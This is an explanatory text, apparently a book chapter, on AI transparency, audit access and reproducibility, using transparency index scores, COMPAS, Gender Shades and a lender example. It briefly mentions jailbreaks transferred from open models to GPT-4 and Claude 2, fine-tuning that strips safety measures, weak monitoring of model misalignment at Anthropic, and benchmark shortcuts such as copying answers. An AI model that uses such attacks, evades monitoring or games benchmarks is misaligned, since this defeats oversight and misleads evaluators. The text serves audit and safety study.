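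*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 foundation model developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. For example, a company can earn one point for naming its five largest sources of licensed data and another for giving details of what it paid.

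Seven of the 23 companies the team contacted sent reports on their own practices. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for 8. Even experts who spent weeks searching overlooked material that the companies had published, so an ordinary customer would probably overlook more.

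Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases. They discussed the rest until they agreed, and sent every company its provisional score. The companies corrected or added to the evidence in their replies, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
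| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers |

In the index's most recent edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The 2025 average can't be compared directly with earlier ones because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, so the sharp drop after the earlier rise doesn't by itself show that transparency collapsed. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and derived 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing several capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. A few changes made the test easier, such as asking for the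 five largest data sources instead of all of them.

The group of companies and the evidence also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new, and all four scored in the bottom half. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the reporting to the researchers, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders would not find. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to the official results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

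Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found companies that declined in 2025 to answer questions they had answered in 2024. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. However, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, even under the stricter rules. The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much the industry changed. The low scores in 2025 are still good evidence that most companies disclosed little that year.

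### The emptiest part of the record

Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data. Wan and colleagues used five indicators: the amount of data, the mix of languages, the mix of subjects, access for outsiders, and a description good enough for others to recreate the data. The average score was 15 per cent, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. Companies did somewhat better on disclosing how they had acquired the data, averaging 31 per cent, but only IBM disclosed its licensed sources.

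Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that IBM was also the only company in the index that described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate them, and the only one that gave outsiders such as auditors access to them. Most of the datasheet questions about the lender's bought-in model would therefore go unanswered, no matter who asked.

In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but none of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its test data overlapped with its training data. A model may have memorised the answers to questions in its training data, so published scores can overstate how well it handles new ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test cases were also in the training data, and a model gets all of those right but gets a fifth of the other 600 wrong. Its developer would report an error rate of 12 per cent,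 but customers should expect 20 per cent on new cases.

Developers may have records that they don't disclose. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33, and Google for 30. Most of these gaps are presumably information asymmetry, where the developer has information that outsiders lack. In other cases, the developer lacks the information too. IBM and Writer said they didn't know how much their business customers used their models or what they used them for. A developer that rents computers may also depend on the owner for figures on energy use, and the researchers gave it the point if it said so and named the owner.

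A developer's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and companies of that type earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want to know about the training data because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. As a paying customer, the lender might have some influence over disclosure, but the applicant whose bank statements the model reads has none.

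The index covers a few prominent companies, and smaller developers have published far more models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 1.7 million by mid-2025. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that over half have incomplete documentation, but they cite no study for the figure.

Newer disclosures haven't filled the gap either. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) looked at the training data summaries that a California law has required since January 2026, and called early compliance broad and vague at best. His example is OpenAI's summary, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright holder could not tell from this summary whether her work was included.

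### Open weights without the recipe

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and examine it. People often call such models open source, but the weights alone don't reveal what data the developer used or how they processed it. For example, publishing the lender's weight of −0.22 for debt wouldn't reveal the 4,000 missing applicants.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that also requires detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against this requirement and found that none came with the data recipe. However, the ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this finding are the OSI's older ones for software. They cover matters such as redistribution and source code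 but not data, so a reader who checked only those would miss the requirement that the releases failed.

These sixteen releases are only some of the open models, and a fuller release is possible. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, has a model card and a data card as components. The data card should describe how people collected the data and the whole process of preparing them, and it must carry a licence that lets others reuse it.

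Developers that release their models' weights tend to disclose more information, but the link is loose. In the 2025 index, two open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged about 80 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, also open-weight developers and more influential, averaged about 30. Writer, which does not release its weights, scored 72.

### What is hard to write down

Even a developer that wanted to complete every form would struggle to document some kinds of data, such as text from the web. Developers collect this text with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The developer can count the pages and list the largest sites, but it can hardly say whether each author knew their text was being collected, as a datasheet requires. Web pages also change or disappear, so a list of addresses won't let anyone recover the same text later.

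The crawler's rules also matter. Orr notes that outsiders don't know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find new pages or decide which to save first. Research shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. As with the lender's refused applicants, the selection happens before anyone has a dataset to describe.

Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can be hard to trace to their original sources. Suppose a developer has an older model write a million sample loan applications and trains a new model on them. The developer can record which model it used and for what purpose, and the index has an indicator for each. But the older model's behavior came from its own training data. If nobody documented those data, the new model's record stops at the older model, just as the lender's record stopped at the credit bureau.

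With human feedback, the data are people's judgements. Developers show workers several answers from a model, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Workers can disagree with each other, and their judgements may change with new instructions, so the ratings mean little without the instructions and some measure of how often workers agreed. Mitchell and colleagues wanted data documentation to include both, along with who the workers were and what they earned. The 2025 index has indicators for the workers' instructions, pay, location and legal protections. A contractor often hires the workers, so the developer may have to ask someone else for this information.

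A card describes one version of a system, but the developer may retrain the model, add a filter or move a threshold a month after release. Suppose the lender's June card gives the threshold as 0, and in September the lender raises it to 0.1 without updating the card. An applicant who scores 0.075 in October is refused, although the card implies approval. Every company in the 2025 index published a change log, but six of the 13, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which can leave customers unsure which model they are using.

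The reasons for people's choices may be the hardest thing to document. Orr argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions and afterwards describe the work as a tidy sequence of steps. For example, an analyst at the lender might delete 300 records with no income figure because they kept crashing the training program. The datasheet might later read "incomplete records were removed", which is true but makes the deletion sound like a policy. A reader would have no reason to ask whether those 300 people were mostly self-employed, or whether the analyst could have filled in the figures from their tax returns.

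Gebru and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2018 by asking creators to fill in the datasheet as they worked. An analyst who has to explain a deletion on the day she makes it is more likely to give the real reason, and may decide to look for the missing incomes instead. But this works only for new datasets. The people who could explain the choices behind the old loan records may have left years ago.

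## What can outsiders learn by testing a system?

Testing can reveal faults that the lender's staff never wrote down, because a tester looks at what the system does. How much she can learn depends on her access. She may have only a list of past decisions, or she may be able to submit her own applications. If the lender cooperates more, she might see the model's parameters, training data or internal records. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a thorough audit needs these deeper kinds of access, but some of the best-known audits had very little access.

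### Outputs only, and how many of them

Suppose a journalist obtains a list of the lender's decisions with each applicant's age group, and nothing about the model. She can compare approval rates, which is the kind of comparison New York City requires for automated hiring tools. If the lender approves 60 per cent of older applicants and 55 per cent of younger ones, the gap might be real or an accident of who happened to apply. The usual formula for the number of cases she needs in each group is:

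n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates. The 1.96 means that if the rates were equal, the test would report a difference only 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 per cent. With rates of 0.60 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 cases per group.

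The number is high because small samples vary a lot. With 1,530 cases per group, the observed gap typically differs from the true one by about 1.8 percentage points (its standard error). An observed gap counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, and a true gap of 5 points will produce an observed gap that large four times out of five. With only 100 cases per group, the standard error is 7 points and the threshold is almost 14, so the journalist would detect the same true gap about one time in nine.

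Smaller gaps are much harder to find, and detecting one of 2.5 points takes about 6,100 cases per group. Small groups are a problem too, since a group that makes up 5 per cent of the lender's 10,000 past applicants would supply only 500 cases.

The refused applicant can't run this test. She has only her own decision, and a refusal would be unsurprising whether the lender approves 60 per cent of people like her or 55. She would need thousands of other people's results, which the lender holds. Even if the journalist ran the test and found the gap, the applicant would not know whether she was refused because of it. The lender refuses 45 of every 100 younger applicants and would still refuse 40 at the older group's rate, but the rates don't show which five would have been approved.

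A gap in approvals also doesn't prove that the lender treats young people unfairly, since they may owe more. If the list included incomes and debts, the journalist could compare applicants with similar finances, but she couldn't account for facts missing from the list.

### COMPAS and two ways to count errors

An outsider can learn more if she also knows the actual outcomes. Courts in several American states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They then checked court records to see who was charged with new crimes over the following two years.

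ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants are below, with medium and high scores both treated as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new charge | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new charge | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new charge | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new charge | 990 | 1,139 |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new charge | 45% | 23% |
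| New charge, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The journalists emphasised the fifth row, which shows that among people who faced no new charge, the program had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied with the measure in the last row. Among people rated higher risk, similar shares of both groups went on to face a new charge, so Northpointe argued that the rating meant much the same for both groups.

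Both calculations are correct. They can diverge because 51 per cent of the Black defendants had a new charge, against 39 per cent of the white defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed how the measures are tied together:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

The false positive rate is ProPublica's measure, and v is Northpointe's. p is the share of the group with a new charge, and m is the share of those people whom the program rated lower risk. If a redesigned program had v at 60 per cent and m at 35 per cent for both groups, the false positive rates would still be 46 and 28 per cent, because p differs. Unless a program predicts perfectly, it cannot have all three measures equal for groups whose p differs.

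Access to the code would not have settled this dispute. A defendant who was never going to reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's measure, and a judge deciding what a score means has reason to care about Northpointe's. Both measures also use new charges as a stand-in for new crimes, although police may arrest one group more readily than another.

Access would, however, have helped explain how the program arrived at its scores. ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal histories and later offences. Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues objected in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this analysis misjudged how COMPAS uses age. They also worked from outputs, so neither team could check its reconstruction against the formula.

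### Choosing the inputs

Black-box access lets a tester submit her own cases. For the lender's formula, this is almost as good as reading it. Suppose the lender's website answers "approved" or "refused" to any figures she enters. With no debt and no credit history, the answer changes from refused to approved at an income of 8.75 thousand. With a debt of 10 thousand and no history, it changes at 36.25 thousand, so each thousand of debt cancels out 2.75 thousand of income. With one year of history and no debt, it changes at 4.375 thousand. She can use these three results to predict every decision the formula will make.

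She can do this only because she assumes that the model adds up three facts. A neural network might treat some rare combination of facts differently, and she can't try them all. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can guarantee that there are none without further assumptions. The results also depend on which cases the tester thinks to try, and developers who know the tests in advance may be able to make a flawed system pass them. She also can't study the system's parts separately. If the lender's fraud filter blocks an application before the model scores it, she sees the same refusal as if the model had rejected it.

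Black-box tests can still be very informative. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to get enough people with darker and lighter skin to compare. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A few dozen photographs per group would have been enough to find a gap that large.

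Buolamwini and Gebru could suspect that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women, but only the companies could check. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions and cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31 per cent of them.

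*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this kind of testing because it works whatever is inside the model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and measures how the system would behave in use. The article treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the title of their paper suggests, since they also consider queries useful.

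Opposition to deeper access has come from companies. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The claim is roughly true of the lender's formula, which a tester can work out from three answers, but much less plausible for a large network.

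### Looking inside the model

An auditor with what Casper and colleagues call white-box access can see a network's parameters and the numbers it computes between input and output. She can also calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of those numbers, or part of the input, changed slightly.

Gradients make it much easier to search for failures. Suppose the lender has switched to a network, and an auditor wants to find two nearly identical applicants who get opposite decisions. From outside, she has to guess which figures to change. With gradients, she can calculate which small changes move the score fastest and follow them to the threshold. According to Casper and colleagues, gradient-guided searches are far more effective than unguided ones for image-recognition systems. Researchers also used gradient-guided searches to find some of the most effective attacks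 on the closed language models GPT-4 and Claude 2. They found the attacks with full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a language model panders to users' politics. From outside, she can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. With access to the model's internal numbers, she can train a second program to predict from them whether a user is conservative or liberal. If that program fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

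The lender's auditor could do the same for an applicant's sex. But the second program might fail because it was badly designed, and methods for interpreting networks have produced convincing results even on untrained networks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect. The evidence isn't proof, though it is stronger than many test cases that revealed no problem.

An auditor who can train the model further can look for abilities that the developer tried to remove. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in large language models by training the models on a small number of harmful examples. Users could do the same if the developer publishes the weights or sells customers the ability to adapt the model.

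Even with white-box access, the auditor can't see the 4,000 missing applicants. She also needs a separate check, such as a cryptographic one, to confirm that the lender uses the model she examined.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models, but a developer can let auditors run their own programs on a model without letting them copy it. Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, which Casper and colleagues compare to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They admit that building a remote system secure and flexible enough for a proper audit is an open research problem.

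### Training data and internal records

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for everything else a developer might show an auditor, such as training data, code, design choices and the results of its own tests. Training data can reveal problems that nobody would find by querying the model. For example, outsiders who searched widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. But finding something in the data doesn't show what the model learned from it, so an auditor still has to test the model.

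Outsiders can learn much more about a system if they also have records of the people it scores, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. At one large hospital, the researchers had the algorithm's scores, the data behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

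They could also find out why, because they knew the developers had trained the program to predict the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients with the same illnesses. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a test of accuracy alone would have found little wrong. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

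Internal records can also show what a developer knew and how it responded. At the lender, an auditor might find an email from an analyst warning about the 4,000 missing applicants, and a reply telling her to carry on. No test of the model could reveal that exchange. But records won't help with questions that nobody at the company looked into.

As of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading companies' models had mostly involved queries and summary documents (Casper et al., 2024). Some auditors have since seen much more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, from August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training and time with its researchers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It had better access to records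 than almost any other outsider, but it did not ask to query the unreleased models and was not able to.

The public saw much less. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version said it seemed plausible that the overall speedup was greater than that, although Anthropic's central estimate was slightly lower than 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning.

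Regulators may get access more easily, because they don't need an invitation. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, argues that the final AI Act, like the draft, effectively sets up qualified transparency. She expects this to have a limited effect, partly because the law relies mainly on providers to assess their own high-risk systems.

Access is also of little use without a definite claim to check. An auditor can test a statement such as "the model wrongly refuses 15 per cent of borrowers who would repay". More access would not by itself solve two problems that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: AI companies seldom make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might escape human control.

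### A trial that didn't need the code

For some questions, a well-designed test is enough even if the testers don't know how the system works. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI program assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible tumours.

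The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms.

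Random assignment makes this convincing. The groups differed only by chance in age, health and other characteristics, so the researchers could attribute a difference in results to the screening method without knowing how the program scores an image. They could also find out about the cancers that screening missed, whereas the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers had planned to show only that AI-supported screening did not raise this rate by more than 20 per cent, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18 per cent. Most of the improvement in detection therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, about 340 against 260, and only a little from having fewer interval cancers.

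The trial tested radiologists and software together, so it doesn't show how well the software would do alone. A new version of the software, or a country with different patients, might need a new trial. A woman whose cancer the screening missed would not learn from the trial why the software rated her scan as it did. But a health service deciding whether to adopt AI-supported screening can get most of its answer from the trial, without the kind of access to code that critics demanded for another mammography system in 2020.

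### What an auditor is allowed to see

A health service can run its own trial, but an auditor often has to rely on what the company shows her. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither.

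The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally competent reviewer with only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring to be stronger.

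## What does it take to reproduce a reported result?

An outsider who doubts a figure that a company or researcher has published about a system can try to obtain it again. Suppose the lender reports that its formula wrongly refuses 15 per cent of borrowers who would repay. An auditor could reproduce this result by applying the lender's method to the lender's own records, or she could replicate it with borrowers from somewhere else. Reproducing it would show that the lender did the calculation it described, and replicating it would also show that the figure holds outside the lender's records. But a failed replication is hard to interpret, because the new borrowers may differ from the lender's.

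### Two words that changed places

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducing a result as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicating it as getting a consistent answer to the same question from a study with its own data.

Some fields have used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round. In the early 1990s, researchers processing seismic recordings began to use "reproducible research" for work published with all its data and code. But in 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, called this "replicability" in the badges it attaches to papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match other fields. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means the same as a "Results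 Reproduced" badge from 2021.

Researchers often write new code from a paper's description but run it on the original data, and definitions differ on whether this is replication. ACM now calls it replication, but the National Academies' definition requires new data. People who count such attempts mostly call them reproductions.

### What the auditor would need

To get the lender's 15 per cent again, the auditor needs:

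- the data, meaning the 6,000 loan records as they stood at the time, and a list of which borrowers the staff kept out of training
- the code, including the steps that clean the records before training
- the hyperparameters, which are settings people choose before training, such as how far the program moves the weights at each adjustment
- the software environment, meaning the versions of the programs involved and sometimes the hardware
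- the evaluation procedure, including the threshold and what counts as an error

The evaluation procedure is easy to overlook. The lender's 15 per cent means 60 wrong refusals among the 400 test borrowers who repaid. Suppose 40 of the 400 repaid late, and 30 of those 40 are among the 60 refusals. An auditor who counts loans repaid late as bad will find 30 wrong refusals among 360 good borrowers, or about 8 per cent, even though she and the lender have both calculated correctly.

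### The mammography dispute

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in *Nature* that an AI system for reading mammograms outperformed radiologists in specific settings. They did not release the training code, because it depended on Google's internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware. They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

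Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. The system combined three neural networks, called the lesion, breast and case models, and they listed what the paper disclosed about training each one:

| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
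| Learning rate schedule (how that size changes) | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer (rule for calculating adjustments) | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Missing |
| Momentum (how far earlier adjustments carry over) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Batch size (examples per adjustment) | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs (length of training) | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

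Eight of the 16 applicable entries were missing, and for the case model the paper gave only the batch size. It also left out the settings for augmentation (the random alteration of training images), which can change a model's performance considerably.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues mainly wanted the code, but they also proposed fallbacks. If the code couldn't run outside Google, the company could still have published it for people to read, or shown on a small public dataset how to process new images. If the scans had to stay private, it could have released the model's predictions with the correct labels so others could redo the statistics. At the very least, some independent investigators should have been able to see the data and verify the analysis. In the University of Toronto's *Call for Transparency and Reproducibility in AI Research* (2020), Haibe-Kains called the study beautiful on paper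 but said it had "little to no scientific value" if others couldn't learn from it.

McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. Any researcher could apply for their largest dataset, the OPTIMAM database, and another group had already published results on it. The other dataset belonged to an American hospital system. Its review board had approved sharing the data with Google's team, but the team had no right to pass it on. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum. Much of their code built on programs that Google had already released. Most of the rest moved data and coordinated training on Google's computers, and they thought this code had "scant scientific value". They declined to release the model because regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, because its parameters might reveal information about patients, and because medical technology has to remain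 a sustainable business.

Of these obstacles, only the American data looks unavoidable for Google, and even there the hospital might have given independent investigators access. Leaving out the settings was avoidable, since the team supplied them once somebody asked. The internal tooling explains why outsiders couldn't run the code, but not why they couldn't read it. The data-handling code also matters more than McKinney and colleagues suggested, because readers would check it for mistakes such as putting one patient's scans in both the training and the test data.

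The case for withholding the model is stronger. Haibe-Kains and colleagues pointed to differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. But McKinney and colleagues were right that researchers were still working out how to protect such models. Withholding the model for commercial reasons was a choice, though, and the same reasons would justify almost any company in keeping almost any model closed.

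McKinney and colleagues said they were cautious about sharing anything derived from patient data, but did not otherwise address the proposal to release predictions and labels. For the lender, the proposal would mean publishing 400 scores and repayment outcomes without names. Anyone could then recompute the error rate, but the list wouldn't show whether those borrowers had been kept out of the training data. A hospital that only wants to know whether AI-supported screening helps patients may not need any of this, as the later Swedish trial showed.

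### Reproducible and wrong

Suppose the lender's analyst fills in the 300 missing incomes instead of deleting those records. Before setting the test borrowers aside, she gives borrowers who repaid the average income of those who repaid, 38 thousand, and borrowers who didn't repay the average of those who didn't, 24 thousand. A flexible model can then learn that an income of exactly 24 thousand in the filled records means "did not repay". The model does well on the test borrowers, but this pattern doesn't help with new applicants, because nobody knows yet whether they will repay. An auditor who runs the lender's code on the lender's data will get exactly the same misleading error rate.

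Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it shouldn't have, often from the test set, which makes its test results look too good. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count doesn't show what share of all machine-learning papers have leakage, because the papers weren't a random sample.

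They sort leakage into eight types. Four arise when researchers don't keep training and test data apart, such as when they leave duplicates in both or prepare them together, as the analyst did. In another type, the model uses a fact it shouldn't have, as when researchers predicted high blood pressure from whether patients took drugs for it. The other three arise when the test data don't match the claim. The researchers may have trained the model on later events than they tested it on, used the same patients for training and testing, or tested on an unrepresentative group. The lender's test group would be unrepresentative even without the analyst's mistake, because its staff had approved everyone in it.

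Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research that predicts civil wars. Of the 124 papers they considered, 12 made such predictions, tested them on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of those 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that, like the lender's formula, adds up weighted facts, and only those four had leakage. One team, for example, had filled in missing values for the training and test data together.

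When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage of the complex models vanished in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth. These figures are differences in the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case in which war broke out above one in which it didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Sharing code and data allowed others to find the mistakes, though it hadn't prevented them.

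Kapoor and Narayanan call such results irreproducible because their definition requires a correct analysis. By the National Academies' definition they are reproducible and wrong.

A correct analysis can also rest on too few cases. Another of the 12 papers reported a score of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score. Rerunning the code would give 0.85 again, but a replication using data on other wars could easily give 0.70.

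To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers justify how they separated their data and chose their inputs. They admit that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

Researchers have continued to find leakage since. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* describes it as a recurring problem in the search for biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease such as cancer), although most demonstrations come from research on methods rather than prospective trials. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* examines it in programs that recognise people's movements from WiFi signals.

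### Checklists and estimates

Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent (*Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, The Gradient). In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited AI studies and excluded eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and reproduced 11 at least partly.

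Sharing code made a large difference. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone. To their surprise, it didn't matter whether the code was well documented, while poor documentation of the data often accompanied failure. Even a programmer who can work out what messy code does can't work out which version of a dataset somebody used.

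Leading AI conferences began introducing reproducibility checklists in 2019, starting with NeurIPS, followed by AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. Authors use these checklists to state whether they have provided details such as code, data and settings. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. They found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent between 2014 and 2024.

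The checklists probably explain only part of the improvement. The share of papers with open code was already growing by 4.2 percentage points a year before 2019, and it grew by 5.8 points a year afterwards. The clearest change was in the share of papers describing their hardware, where growth rose from 0.5 to 7.6 points a year. Checklists seem better at getting authors to describe their hardware than at getting them to release material they had planned to withhold.

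Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64 per cent of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28 per cent in 2014. They didn't test any. They took the success rates of Gundersen and colleagues, 86 per cent with code and data and 33 per cent with data alone, and applied them to the 64 per cent of papers that shared both and the 27 per cent that used open data without sharing code:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

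The 86 per cent figure comes from just seven studies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 97 per cent. It also counts partial successes. The growth in sharing is well established, but it is still uncertain how many papers could be reproduced.

### Agents that attempt it

AI agents can now attempt reproductions themselves, and they do best when a paper's authors have released working code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Bench, where an agent has to get a paper's code running and report the results. They first had to repair the benchmark because 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying an answer from an existing file. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that the tasks come from a platform biased toward projects that were already reproducible,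 which makes them easier than average.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided that bias by grouping 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released. For each paper, they fixed in advance which result the agent had to reproduce and how close it had to come. A separate language model then graded the logs and outputs and treated the agent's own report as unproven.

| What the authors released | Share of papers at the conference | Papers the best agent reproduced |
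|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent trains the model | 44% | 27% |
| No code, so the agent writes it | 13% | 15% |

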